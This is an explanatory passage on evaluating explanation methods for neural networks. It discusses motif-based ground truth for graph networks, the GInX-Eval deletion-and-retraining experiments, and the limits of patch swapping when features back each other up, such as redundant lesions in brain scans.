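*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that smaller motifs predict the class about as well as the planted house motif. It recommends searching for the most compact motif that leads a specific network to the right class, and using that as the network's ground truth. This fits the ground truth to the network, but choosing a single motif leaves out any alternatives the network could also have used.

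Swapping patches has an advantage over deleting them, because the new patch looks like something from the training data. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show that deletion can be misleading. They trained a network to distinguish graphs with a planted house from graphs with a planted grid, then removed links in different orders. Its accuracy fell even when they removed links outside the house or grid first, presumably because it had not been trained on such damaged graphs.

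Amara and colleagues therefore trained the network a little more after each removal. Removing links outside the motifs then did no harm, while removing the 10% of links ranked highest in the ground truth caused a sharp drop. This is good evidence that the motifs contain information the rest of the graph can't replace.

However, extra training also changes the model being tested. If a LIN network relies on the T and someone removes the T from all the images, the network can learn to use the L instead. Its accuracy recovers, and the T appears unimportant although the original network depended on it. In the same test on a real dataset of molecules, Amara and colleagues removed half of the links at random and the retrained network was still 85% accurate, which shows how much room there can be for such substitution.

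Swapping patches without retraining avoids this problem, but swapping one patch at a time still misses features that back each other up. For example, a brain scan from EXACT might have three lesions, all round or all irregular, and a network might classify it by majority vote among them. Replacing a lesion with one from a random scan gives the following results.

| Lesions replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
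| One | 100% |
| Two | 75% |
| All three | 50% |

If the benchmark's makers replaced only one lesion at a time, they would remove all three from the ground truth and leave it empty, even though the network uses only these lesions. Replacing lesions in pairs would show that the network depends on them, but it wouldn't settle whether a correct heatmap has to show two lesions or all three.

The benchmark's makers would also have to decide how small a drop counts as no effect. Accuracy can miss an effect, since a network can become much less confident without making more mistakes, so it is better to record the change in output for each image. They would also need to test areas outside the ground truth, because a network may use a suppressor there. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should highlight suppressors. On smoothed backgrounds, swapped patches no longer match their surroundings,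 so a network that uses neighbouring pixels to subtract noise would make errors even if the new patch came from an image of the same class.
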